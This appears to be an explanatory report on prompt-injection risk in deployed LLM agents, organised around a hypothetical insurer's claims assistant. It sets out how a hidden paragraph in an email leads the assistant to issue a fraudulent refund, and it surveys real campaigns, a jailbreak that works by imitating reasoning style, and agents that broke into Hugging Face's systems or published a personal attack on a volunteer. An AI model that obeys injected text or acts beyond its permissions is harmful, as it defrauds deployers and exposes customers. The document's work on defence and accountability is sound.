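# Securing LLM deployments in organisations: risk ownership, incident response and accepting residual risk

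## What prompt injection is and why some risk remains

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies first used these models mainly as chatbots. Many now connect them to email, customer records and payment systems, so the model's output can trigger actions such as sending a message or paying a refund. A language model that can act through such tools is usually called an agent.

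Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that an LLM will process and gets the model to follow them. The term dates from 2022, and OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks it first among the dangers to LLM applications. Nobody has yet found a way to make a model immune. An organisation that uses an agent to process text from outside therefore takes on a risk that good design can reduce but not remove, and someone there has to be accountable for the risk that remains.

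### One text from several sources

An LLM application is ordinary software that calls a model. For each call, the software builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request if there is one, and any outside content the task requires, such as a web page, document or email. It converts all of this into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. If the resulting text contains a request to use a tool, in a format the developer has defined, the software carries out the request.

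Most applications use markers to show which text came from the application's developer and which came from elsewhere, but the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text. Model developers train models to give priority to instructions marked as the application developer's. This training works most of the time, but nothing in the mechanism enforces that priority.

OWASP's definitions, which Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* quotes, distinguish two forms of the attack. In direct prompt injection, the user's input changes the model's behaviour. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in outside material such as a website or a file, and the person who wrote them may have no access to the system.

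A hypothetical insurer hands its small claims to an agent, the claims assistant. The assistant reads every email sent to the claims address, which anyone can write to. It has tools to look up policy records, send replies and issue refunds. The payment software, which contains no language model, rejects any refund above £200 and any after the fiftieth in a day. No employee checks a refund before the money is sent.

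A stranger writes in about a suitcase damaged on a flight. They have bought a cheap policy, so the policy number is real. The visible message is polite and routine. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, they have added a paragraph written like an internal memo: the claims team has checked this case, the assistant should refund £200 to the account below, and the reply should mention only that the claim is in progress.

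The application strips the formatting from the email, so the white paragraph becomes text like any other. It then builds the prompt from the insurer's instructions (including a rule that refunds need evidence of damage), the policy record and the email. A memo about a checked and approved case makes the model more likely to produce a refund request, and on some attempts it does. The application passes the request to the payment software, where it passes both checks because the sum is not above £200 and this is only the twelfth refund of the day. The software pays the refund, and the log entry looks like those for the eleven earlier refunds.

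This is indirect injection, because the insurer runs the assistant and the email is outside content. The line between direct and indirect injection is blurry, since a claimant who writes to the assistant and gets an answer looks much like a user. Some researchers have dropped the distinction. The insurer mainly needs to know that a stranger wrote the text.

### The argument from the next token

The best-known argument that this weakness will last comes from the UK government's cyber security agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to correct the comparison that many security professionals make between the two attacks.

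SQL is the language software uses to query databases. Websites used to build queries by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a name field could change the command, and might read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with an empty slot, and the database engine treats whatever the visitor types as a value for that slot, never as a command. Attacks of this kind peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

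A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a prompt has no separate slot for values, and a model uses every token in the same way, to predict the next one. Developers can train a model to favour some passages, mark outside content as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He is most doubtful about lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

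He proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy. This is an old term in computer security for a program that has more authority than the person making a request, and that the person can steer into using that authority for them. In Norm Hardy's 1988 example, a compiler had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Programmers can fix this kind of deputy by making the compiler use the user's own permissions whenever it writes the user's output, since the program can keep track of whose request it is serving. An LLM can't do this reliably, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

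He draws two practical rules from this. The designer should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can reach. And when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party, a rule he takes from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The claims assistant breaks the second rule because it issues refunds from the insurer's account while reading email from a stranger, who has no right to issue them.

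This argument shows why no guarantee against prompt injection exists today, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. David C says only that injection "may never be totally mitigated". People also receive both orders and tricks through the same senses. In Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because the worker knows who is asking and what the job allows. Con artists sometimes get past such defences, but doing so takes effort. Schneier and Raghavan consider current models far more gullible than people, and they say nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through one channel could ever be immune.

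An experiment from 2026 supports the NCSC's side. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied whether models can tell privileged text from untrusted text. According to Willison's (2026) summary, they found that models rely more on a passage's style than on the markers around it. In one case, the researchers added a few lines to a user's request for drug-making instructions. The lines imitated a model's private reasoning and cited an invented policy that allowed such help if the user was wearing green. They could override the training of an open model, gpt-oss-20b. The fake internal memo in the suitcase email relies on the same weakness.

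### What a design can guarantee

The NCSC argument is about models. A system contains more than its model, so it can be safe in certain respects even when the model is not. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this point. Its main principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways of arranging an agent so that this holds, or nearly holds.

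The strictest arrangement is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so nothing in them can influence it. In a looser arrangement, the model writes its plan before it reads any outside content. If asked to send today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then writing one email to one address. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but can still change what the email says.

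Other designs split the work between a privileged model, which has the tools and never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes along the quarantined model's answers as sealed variables, which the privileged model can move around without reading. CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, extends this approach by having the privileged model write a small program for the task, which then runs on the untrusted data. For tasks that fit, these designs give firm guarantees about which actions can happen, however cleverly the attacker words the text.

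The insurer could rebuild the claims assistant so that a quarantined model reads each email and returns only four items: a policy number, a date, a type of loss from a fixed list, and a sum. Ordinary code would check the form of each item, compare it with the policy record, apply the refund rules and pay only into the bank account already on file. At worst, the white paragraph in the suitcase email could then make the model report a false date or sum. The stranger could get the same result by lying in the visible part of the email, which insurers have long experience of dealing with. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly observe that the best move left to someone attacking a file-sorting agent is to make a file pass for an invoice, which they could also do by sending a fake invoice.

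The rebuilt assistant is also less useful. When a customer explains an unusual situation in three paragraphs, the details don't fit into four fields, and an employee has to take over. The safest replies come from templates, because an attacker's email can influence any reply that a model drafts after reading it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most of them cannot support tasks in which the right next step depends on something the agent reads along the way. Handling claims by email is largely a task of that kind. The survey also counts 33 defences that need extra computation, 18 of them because they rely heavily on another LLM.

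### Whether 2026 changed the picture

Later work has reduced this trade-off, at least in tests. *AgentSys* (2026) uses isolated worker agents to read outside content and pass the main agent only short values in a set format. On AgentDojo, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks than an undefended one did (64.4% against 63.5%). *PlanGuard* (2026) adds a planner that never sees outside content and checks the agent's actions against the planner's list, and no attack succeeded on the benchmark its developers used. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) moves the authorisation check into the core of the operating system, where injected text cannot change the decision.

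It is less clear how far such results apply to the claims assistant. A planner given only the insurer's standing instructions would include "issue a refund" in its plan, because refunds are the assistant's job. A fraudulent refund, with the wrong recipient or the wrong grounds, would still match that plan, so catching it requires a further check.

The models themselves have also become much harder to attack than the chatbots of 2023. In June 2026, Willison reported on a public contest in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret. None succeeded. In August, Anthropic published an outside firm's test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which all 720 injection attempts against three recent models failed.

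The contest was easier to defend than an insurer's inbox, however, because the assistant's owner had told it never to reveal credentials or run commands on the basis of an email, and a claims assistant can't be given a similar ban on issuing refunds. Attacks also continued to succeed. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Another researcher got Claude's chat product to leak a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow links that spelled out the answers letter by letter. Later in August, Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code that by his account works 80% of the time, in the same protected mode that had withstood the 720 attempts. It hid malicious code in an archive that the agent unpacked. One commentator objected that this was not strictly prompt injection because the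 model had never followed an injected instruction, though the distinction may matter little to the machine's owner.

Willison thinks training has made injection much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage. Google's security team takes a similar view of its office products. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that injection is not a problem to be solved once and then set aside. The NCSC's conclusion therefore still holds for agents that must act on what strangers write, although any single attack is now much less likely to succeed.

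### What criminals are doing with it

Most knowledge of indirect injection comes from researchers attacking systems with permission. There is less evidence of criminal use, but that evidence grew during 2026.

Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion public web pages for prompt injections and found mainly pranks, attempts to influence search results and amateur experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though their sophistication was low. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search did not cover email, the only channel through which an injection could reach the claims assistant. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint described web pages containing complete PayPal payment instructions for any agent able to make payments, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither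 company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

By July there were real campaigns. One used a fake documentation page to tell coding agents they must buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The security company Zscaler ran its own agent against the page with 26 models, and four made the payment (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Proofpoint found sellers on closed criminal forums offering tools that generate injected emails, PDFs and calendar invitations, from about $150 a month. Proofpoint had not yet seen the email technique in regular or large-scale use, and it guesses that this is because tricking people still works well enough.

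The closest parallel to the suitcase email appeared in October, when the email security company Barracuda described phishing messages with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one example, in which an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a false priority item to its summary, changing a supplier's payment details. An employee still had to send the money, a step the claims assistant would remove. Barracuda did not say how common such messages are.

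Prompt injections can also come from legitimate companies. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, a practice it had adopted to combat abuse.

### Inherent risk, safeguards and residual risk

In risk management, inherent risk is the risk a system carries before anyone applies safeguards, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen safeguards are in place.

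The claims assistant's inherent risk is the risk it would pose if it could read strangers' emails and pay out any sum from the insurer's account. This is hypothetical, because the insurer built in limits from the start. Under those limits, the most an attacker can take through refunds is 50 times £200, or £10,000 a day. A better-trained model would make an attack less likely to succeed, which the limits don't do, but it wouldn't lower that maximum. An insurer would want both, but it can rely on the limits in a different way, because no wording in an email can change them.

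Human approval is a popular but less reliable safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and a test by Anthropic supports this warning. The company inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid software testers, who had to approve each step of a coding agent's work. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it. It is unclear whether an employee who approves claims all day would do better.

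Government agencies accept that some risk will remain. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong and to consider whether a lower-risk solution could do the job instead of an agent. In August the NCSC urged organisations to limit what agents can reach, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down at once, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). David C adds that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

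The insurer's residual risk is more than £10,000 in refunds, because that limit is daily and an attack that starts on a Friday evening can run until someone checks the log on Monday. Fifty fraudulent refunds also use up the day's allowance, so honest claimants get no refunds until the next morning. Neither refund limit applies to the other two tools. An attacker could use a hidden paragraph to request that another customer's address and claims history be included in the reply. This involves no refund, so it never reaches the payment software.

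## Who owns the risk inside an organisation

Someone at the insurer has to answer for the refunds and customer records that an attacker could still get out of the claims assistant. Risk managers call this person the risk owner, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* reproduces this definition from Guide 73, ISO's 2009 vocabulary of risk terms. ISO dropped the term from its best-known risk standard, ISO 31000, when it cut that standard's definitions from 29 to 8 in 2018, according to ASSP, a society of safety professionals.

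A risk owner in ISO's sense must have both accountability and authority, so a manager who must explain a loss but could not have changed anything beforehand does not qualify. The owner doesn't have to carry out the response to the risk personally. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, allows for a separate risk manager who runs and monitors the response the organisation has chosen.

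### The risk and the safeguard

A control owner runs one safeguard. At the insurer, the payments manager looks after the software that enforces the refund limits. Suppose an attacker takes the full £10,000 on a Saturday. The payments manager can show that the limits worked as specified. The risk owner is a different person, who has to explain why the insurer thought it could bear a loss of that size in a day.

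Textbooks disagree about how far to separate risk ownership from control ownership. Packt's *Risk Ownership and Accountability* recommends that risk owners also own the associated controls. That would be awkward here because the payment software probably serves other parts of the insurer too.

The words "responsible" and "accountable" mark a similar difference. Managers often record both roles in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. According to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), one or more responsible people do the work, and a single accountable person can approve or reject the activity. The engineer who writes the claims assistant's prompt and the supervisor who reads its refund log are each responsible for part of its operation, but neither can decide whether the insurer should keep paying refunds automatically.

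"Responsible" has a second, backward-looking sense, describing the person whose conduct led to a failure. Reviewers who confuse the two senses may blame the engineer for a risk that someone else decided to take.

### The argument that nobody can own it

This scheme seems hard to apply to prompt injection. An owner needs authority over what determines the risk. For an agent, that includes the model, the prompt, the content sources, the tool permissions and how people use the system. Different teams control these, so nobody below the top executives has enough authority to own the risk, and the top executives have little time to oversee a claims inbox.

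The claim that different teams own different parts of a deployment has good support. At a security conference in 2026, Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, described a typical division in which data scientists own the models, an operations team owns the production pipeline, the product team owns the integration and the lawyers own compliance. According to ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious* (2026), he placed security teams "at the end of the line", protecting systems they neither designed nor fully control.

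Vintz has products to sell, but academic researchers found much the same. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents for users. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or lay outside what they saw as their job. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, whose code introduced a vulnerability. Fixing it was "not a priority" for the other team, so the developer's team had to find a workaround. Another developer, who said "I'm the tech guy", accepted responsibility for making the agent's behaviour reproducible but said anything beyond that was the organisation's responsibility. Eight of the 35 raised unclear accountability for an agent's actions as a risk in itself.

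All 35 participants worked for one company, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But they had all worked on reducing agents' risks, and developers who haven't are unlikely to have a clearer idea of who owns those risks.

Control of the claims assistant would be divided similarly. Engineers choose the model and write the prompt. The claims department sets the refund rules, the IT department grants access to policy records, and finance runs the payment software. Nobody at the insurer has authority over the strangers who send the emails.

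### Why fraud has an owner anyway

Organisations appoint people to own risks that depend partly on outsiders, such as insurance fraud and phishing. Insurance fraud depends on how the insurer sells policies, checks claims and makes payments, as well as on the honesty of claimants. Phishing depends on email filters, staff training, payment rules and the attacker's skill. If an owner needed authority over everything that determines a risk, no organisation could assign an owner to any outside threat.

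A person can own a risk without directly controlling every part of it. The University of Oregon's *Risk Owner Roles and Responsibilities* describes the owner as a senior, accountable person who coordinates the people who own parts of a risk. On this view, the owner of the injection risk needs to be able to make the other teams act, or to reach someone who can.

A new model or content source can change an agent's exposure overnight, whereas fraud changes slowly and leaves years of loss figures. This difference gives the agent's risk owner a strong claim to hear about such changes in advance and to refuse them, but it doesn't make the role impossible to fill.

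The power to switch the assistant off may also provide much of the missing authority. A head of claims who can't give the IT department orders can still keep the assistant off until IT removes its access to customers' home addresses, which gives IT a reason to act quickly.

This works only while the insurer can manage without the assistant. If it has let most of its claims handlers go, switching the assistant off would leave thousands of emails unanswered, so the threat to do it is no longer credible. The switch also has to work. In *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), a survey by ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 32% thought they could do it within an hour.

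An owner in that position has what *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) calls nominal responsibility, a formal duty without the authority to intervene. The study, which combines 15 papers with interviews of 27 AI professionals, goes further than the argument about teams. It argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. It adds that the arrangement itself can change, and an insurer can change its own.

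This is also why it doesn't follow that the top executives must own the risk. Claims, engineering and finance may have no common boss except the chief executive, but the chief executive can give the head of claims a veto over changes to the assistant. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that human organisations usually handle divided contributions through a chain of command. The argument is still right that no existing job comes with enough authority over prompt injection. Someone senior has to grant that authority deliberately, or the named owner won't have the power to manage the risk.

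Many technology executives may be in roughly that position. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 of them worldwide, and two-thirds of the chief information officers (CIOs) and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Among the 130 respondents in the UK and Ireland, the figure was 62%. However, full control is a high standard, and many executives do not have it over their ordinary software either.

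### Who owns AI risk at present

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked who looks after AI risk. None of the published questions was about prompt injection in particular.

The most detailed survey is WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026). WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, paid The Harris Poll to question 300 senior executives in the United States in May and June. When asked which role was primarily responsible for managing AI risk, 30% named the CIO, 15% named the CISO (the head of information security), and 14% said several roles shared it. When asked who would be primarily liable if an AI agent caused financial or regulatory harm, 26% named the CIO, still the most common answer, but only 6% named the CISO.

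Only 4% of the 100 top executives said that responsibility for managing AI risk was shared, compared with 20% of the 200 vice presidents. WitnessAI concludes that top executives tend to believe they have assigned an owner, while vice presidents are far more likely to describe ownership as diffuse. That is plausible, but the two groups may work at different companies, so the survey can't show that any particular executive was mistaken.

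ISACA surveyed a much larger sample, more than 3,400 people worldwide in auditing, security, privacy and related work, and asked who would bear ultimate responsibility for harm from an AI system. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the CIO or chief technology officer (18%) and the CISO (13%). One in five didn't know.

Security teams lead the protection of AI in 53% of organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). The survey had 300 responses from IT and security professionals in summer 2025, and Google paid for it and helped write the questions. Leading the protection is closer to owning the controls than to owning the risk, so the result is compatible with the low figures for the CISO elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026)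 reports on a later survey by the same alliance, of 228 IT and security professionals. Most of the organisations already had agents in core systems, but ownership of the agents' access to company systems was fragmented.

HiddenLayer (2026), another AI security vendor, reports that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. This figure is too uncertain to rely on much. "Conflict" could cover anything from a budget dispute to a safeguard that nobody runs, and the sample size is unclear. The company's press release gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders, while the page for its report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), refers to more than 500 security professionals.

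Together, the surveys show fairly clearly that organisations haven't settled on one role to own the risk. They don't establish which choice works best, because none compared losses under different owners.

### Five candidates

The CISO is the obvious first choice. Blake Entrekin, a deputy CISO at the security company HackerOne, thought so when he first heard the question. In *Who Should Own AI Risk at Your Organization?*, he reasons that senior security leaders already own the top security risks. They understand the attack and have staff who can watch for it. But a CISO doesn't decide whether the insurer automates its claims and gains nothing when the assistant saves money. A CISO would be tempted to use a veto, but without one would be answering for other people's choices. It is also risky for the same people to set up the safeguards and judge the result. Vintz described a financial institution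 where the security team misconfigured an internal assistant, which then exposed confidential documents to thousands of employees.

The consultancy Deloitte proposes that the CISO act as a coordinator who defines security controls and makes sure each risk has an owner. It surveyed 662 senior technology leaders between December 2025 and February 2026, and only 49% of their organisations reported having a CISO.

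The head of the business unit, here the head of claims, is a suitable risk owner because they benefit from the assistant and have the budget for the alternatives. They can return the work to employees, and they already decide how much ordinary fraud is worth chasing. Packt's *Risk owners and control owners* supports this choice, as it calls for a single manager who can fund the response to a risk and speak for it with authority.

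However, a head of claims who can spot false claims for suitcases may know nothing about attacks that use hidden text. They may also need the assistant's savings to meet their targets, which gives them a reason to think the risk is small. And if the assistant reveals a customer's address, the person harmed may never have made a claim. Letting the CISO advise the head of claims and escalate disagreements would help with the first two problems. The third raises the question of whether the head of claims may accept such a risk on the insurer's behalf at all.

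An engineering lead is closer to the causes. They can narrow a permission in an afternoon and are likely to hear of a new data source first, but they work to a deadline someone else sets. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 22 of 35 developers said reducing risks added engineering costs, and nine had put off such work under time pressure. An engineering lead makes a good control owner, but usually can't refuse to build what the business has asked for.

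Some companies have a chief AI officer, who can see every agent in the organisation and stop one team from repeating another's mistake. This helps with prompt injection because all the agents share the same weakness. But the officer may have been hired to increase the use of AI, and may have no say over how claims or payments work. The officer would therefore be better suited to keeping the register of agents and setting common rules for them than to owning the risk of each one.

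The case for a committee is that no single person knows enough. Entrekin proposes a council of department heads, led by the data protection officer or another senior privacy official, but warns that if all the teams own the risk together, no one will. Packt's textbook says that a risk should go to an individual, because giving it to a department circumvents ownership. However, ISO's definition allows the owner to be an "entity", and the Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211* accepts a governing body as the authority accountable for an organisation's whole system of risk management. A committee is less suited to owning the risk of a single agent, because decisions may be needed quickly. A council that meets monthly can advise on a new tool but can't respond to an urgent problem between meetings.

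The head of claims has the strongest case for owning the claims assistant's risk, because letting software make unchecked payments to people outside the organisation is a business decision and its cost appears in the claims budget. The choice is less clear for an email assistant that every employee uses, because no single business unit is responsible for it. The CIO, the most common answer in the WitnessAI survey, may be the better owner in that case.

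### The claims assistant on one page

The table shows one way for the insurer to divide the work. The head of claims owns the risk throughout, even when someone else is accountable for a task.

| Task or decision | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the assistant runs, and for which claims | Head of claims | Claims operations manager | CISO, engineering lead, data protection officer | Chief executive |
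| Writing and testing the prompt | Engineering lead | Engineers | Claims operations manager, CISO | Head of claims |
| Keeping the refund limits working | Payments manager | Payments engineers | Engineering lead | Head of claims, CISO |
| Changing a permission, such as the £200 limit | Head of claims | Engineering lead, payments manager | CISO, finance director, data protection officer | Claims staff, internal audit |
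| Adding a content source | Head of claims | Engineering lead | CISO, data protection officer, whoever manages the source | Payments manager, claims staff |
| Moving to a new model version | Engineering lead | Engineers | CISO | Head of claims |
| Reading the refund log | Claims operations manager | Claims supervisors | CISO's team | Head of claims |

A small technical change to an assistant's permissions can increase the organisation's potential losses. Suppose customers complain that the assistant can't settle claims of £300, and someone proposes raising the limit to £500. An engineer could make the change in minutes, but it would raise the most an attacker could take in refunds from £10,000 to £25,000 a day. The head of claims decides whether the insurer can bear the larger loss before the engineering lead and the payments manager carry out the change.

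New content is easier to miss because the assistant's permissions can all stay the same. Suppose the engineers want the assistant to consult a luggage repairer's online price list before it settles a claim. A hidden instruction in an email affects only the handling of that email, but the price list would go into the prompt for every suitcase claim. Anyone who could alter that page could try to influence honest customers' refunds, for instance by sending the money to another account. Reviewing only the assistant's permissions would not reveal this change, so the insurer needs a separate row for what the assistant reads.

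The engineering lead is responsible for the new model version because it calls for testing more than business judgement. If the tests show that attacks succeed more often, the head of claims has to decide again whether the assistant should run. The provider may also change the model without the insurer asking, so the insurer needs to know which changes the provider has promised to announce.

Deloitte recommends a similar map of decision rights for each important use of AI, showing who can approve it and who can pause it. The map needs people's names as well as job titles, and someone has to keep it up to date. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues found that accountability erodes over time as developers hand over to others and systems change. A map drawn up when the assistant launched may still name an engineer who has left.

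### A tool that nobody approved

The table depends on the insurer knowing which agents it has, but organisations often don't know. "Shadow AI" is the common name for AI that people use at work outside the approved channels. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn of 31,000 people, in which 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. More than half of the AI users were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. In 2026, 76% of the organisations in HiddenLayer's survey called shadow AI a definite or probable problem, up from 61% a year earlier.

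Suppose a claims handler who has fallen behind uses a personal subscription to connect an AI add-on to the claims mailbox. The add-on summarises emails, drafts replies and opens policy records under the handler's own login. A paragraph hidden in a stranger's email now reaches a second agent, which nobody at the insurer has tested and whose actions are logged as the handler's. The refund limits do not restrict what this agent might reveal in a reply.

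The handler caused this and may face discipline, but can't own the risk because a handler has no authority to take chances with other customers' records. The head of claims has that authority but didn't know. The risk may therefore seem to have had no owner until someone discovered the add-on.

The insurer can avoid that gap by treating employees' habit of connecting unapproved tools as a separate risk from any particular tool. Because the habit is foreseeable, the insurer can assign that risk an owner before a particular tool appears. The CIO is a natural choice because they control which applications can connect to company mailboxes. When the add-on is discovered, the head of claims must either have it removed or accept the risk of keeping it. The CIO must account for any harm it causes before that decision.

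Banning such tools is the simplest response, and Samsung did so in 2023 after employees uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot. A ban may achieve little if employees go on hiding what they use. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a modelling study in which prohibition left the risk close to its level under baseline measures alone. The study did not observe real offices, but its result fits the survey evidence about concealment. The CIO would need ways to find the tools and an approved alternative that people want to use.

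In some organisations, the handler wouldn't have broken any rule. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that in IBM's 2026 study of data breaches at 602 organisations, 35% had no AI governance policy and another 33% were still developing one. The article points out that IBM sponsored the study and sells the kind of products its findings favour.

The case is harder when no employee has connected anything. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) notes that shadow AI can also enter through AI features in software an organisation already uses. If the supplier of the mailbox software adds an assistant in an update, the people who manage that software are the most likely to notice, but they may not be the strictest about controlling AI use. When WitnessAI asked executives where ungoverned AI use was most common, 47% named IT and infrastructure, compared with 34% for sales.

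### "The agent did it"

After an AI agent causes a loss, an organisation may say that the agent acted on its own and that no employee chose the harmful action. This defence received wide attention in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Many public commentators called the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that this wording helps the company. They say that managers had set the agents' goals and safeguards and that staff let the work continue after warnings, so investigators should start with those decisions. In their view, starting with why the model behaved as it did makes the event look new and unforeseeable, which is what a company in that position would like people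 to believe.

The article is an opinion piece, and it overstates its case by treating a model's outputs as simply the result of human decisions. Nobody at the insurer would have decided to pay the stranger with the suitcase, and the engineers would need to understand why the model did so to make a repeat less likely. The insurer can still be held to account because it knew that such an email might work and chose to let the assistant issue refunds without a check. This holds even if nobody could have predicted which email would succeed.

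The agent can't take the insurer's place. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues treat accountability as having to justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A model can produce a justification, but no one can fine or dismiss the model. One of their interviewees compared this to a dog bite, where the victim sues the dog's owner.

In one reported case, an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source system, published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. The agent used a human-looking identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it, so observers had only the agent to blame. A customer of the insurer would know whom to hold responsible, because the insurer's name is on the policy.

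The employee closest to an agent's mistake can also be blamed for it. One developer told Lee and colleagues that an agent was "just a tool for the office worker", who was to blame if it worked badly. Another objected that "you don't want to fire an employee" over an agent's mistake. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who are held liable for failures they could not have prevented. At the insurer, the supervisor is most likely to be in this position, because they find out what happened on Saturday only when they open the refund log on Monday.

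*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that reviews after an AI failure can easily treat the model as if it were the organisation. It adds that punishing a company afterwards does not stop an agent while it is acting, so the company has to build its accountability into the system beforehand. The insurer's review could record that the assistant issued fifty fraudulent refunds on a Saturday, and that the head of claims had approved automatic refunds seven days a week but log checks on only five. The head of claims can change that arrangement.

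## What the model provider answers for and what the deployer answers for

The provider is the company that supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, in this case the insurer. The head of claims can have someone read the refund log on Saturdays, but only the provider can change how the model reacts to a hidden paragraph. Both companies influence whether the suitcase email succeeds, so they need to settle who does what to prevent it and who pays if it succeeds.

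### From cloud computing to AI

Organisations faced a similar problem when they began renting computers and software from cloud companies. Under the usual arrangement, called shared responsibility, the cloud company secures what it runs, such as the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer secures what it puts there and decides who may use it. The exact division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to install the security updates, while one that subscribes to a finished email service leaves them to the supplier. In both cases the customer looks after its own data and its employees' accounts.

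Even in cloud computing, people dispute which security failures are the provider's responsibility and which are the customer's. In 2019 an intruder got past a firewall that Capital One, a US bank, had misconfigured, and copied the records of more than 100 million people from the Amazon servers where the bank stored them. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million. Two senators argued that Amazon should have hardened the internal service the intruder exploited, and Amazon released a better-protected version of it within months.

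The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) applies the idea to AI. The coalition (CoSAI) is an industry body whose founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the framework, providers answer for the model's robustness, its safety training, the servers it runs on and a standard set of guardrails, which are checks that block some inputs and outputs. Deployers, which CoSAI calls "consumers", control the prompt and the other content the model receives, add filters to the application, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

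The insurer could count as either a provider or a consumer under CoSAI's division, because its claims assistant is both an agent and an application. CoSAI classes "agent developers" as providers and "application developers" as consumers. If the insurer had bought the assistant from a claims software company, that company would be a customer of the model provider and a provider to the insurer. CoSAI's division also leaves out the permissions of an agent's tools, although these determine how much the insurer can lose.

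Google's *Controls*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, lists 24 safeguards and labels each with who can implement it. Six are labelled only "Model Consumers", including limiting an agent's permissions, asking a user to approve its actions and logging what it does. Three are labelled only "Model Creators", and all three concern the data used to train or evaluate a model.

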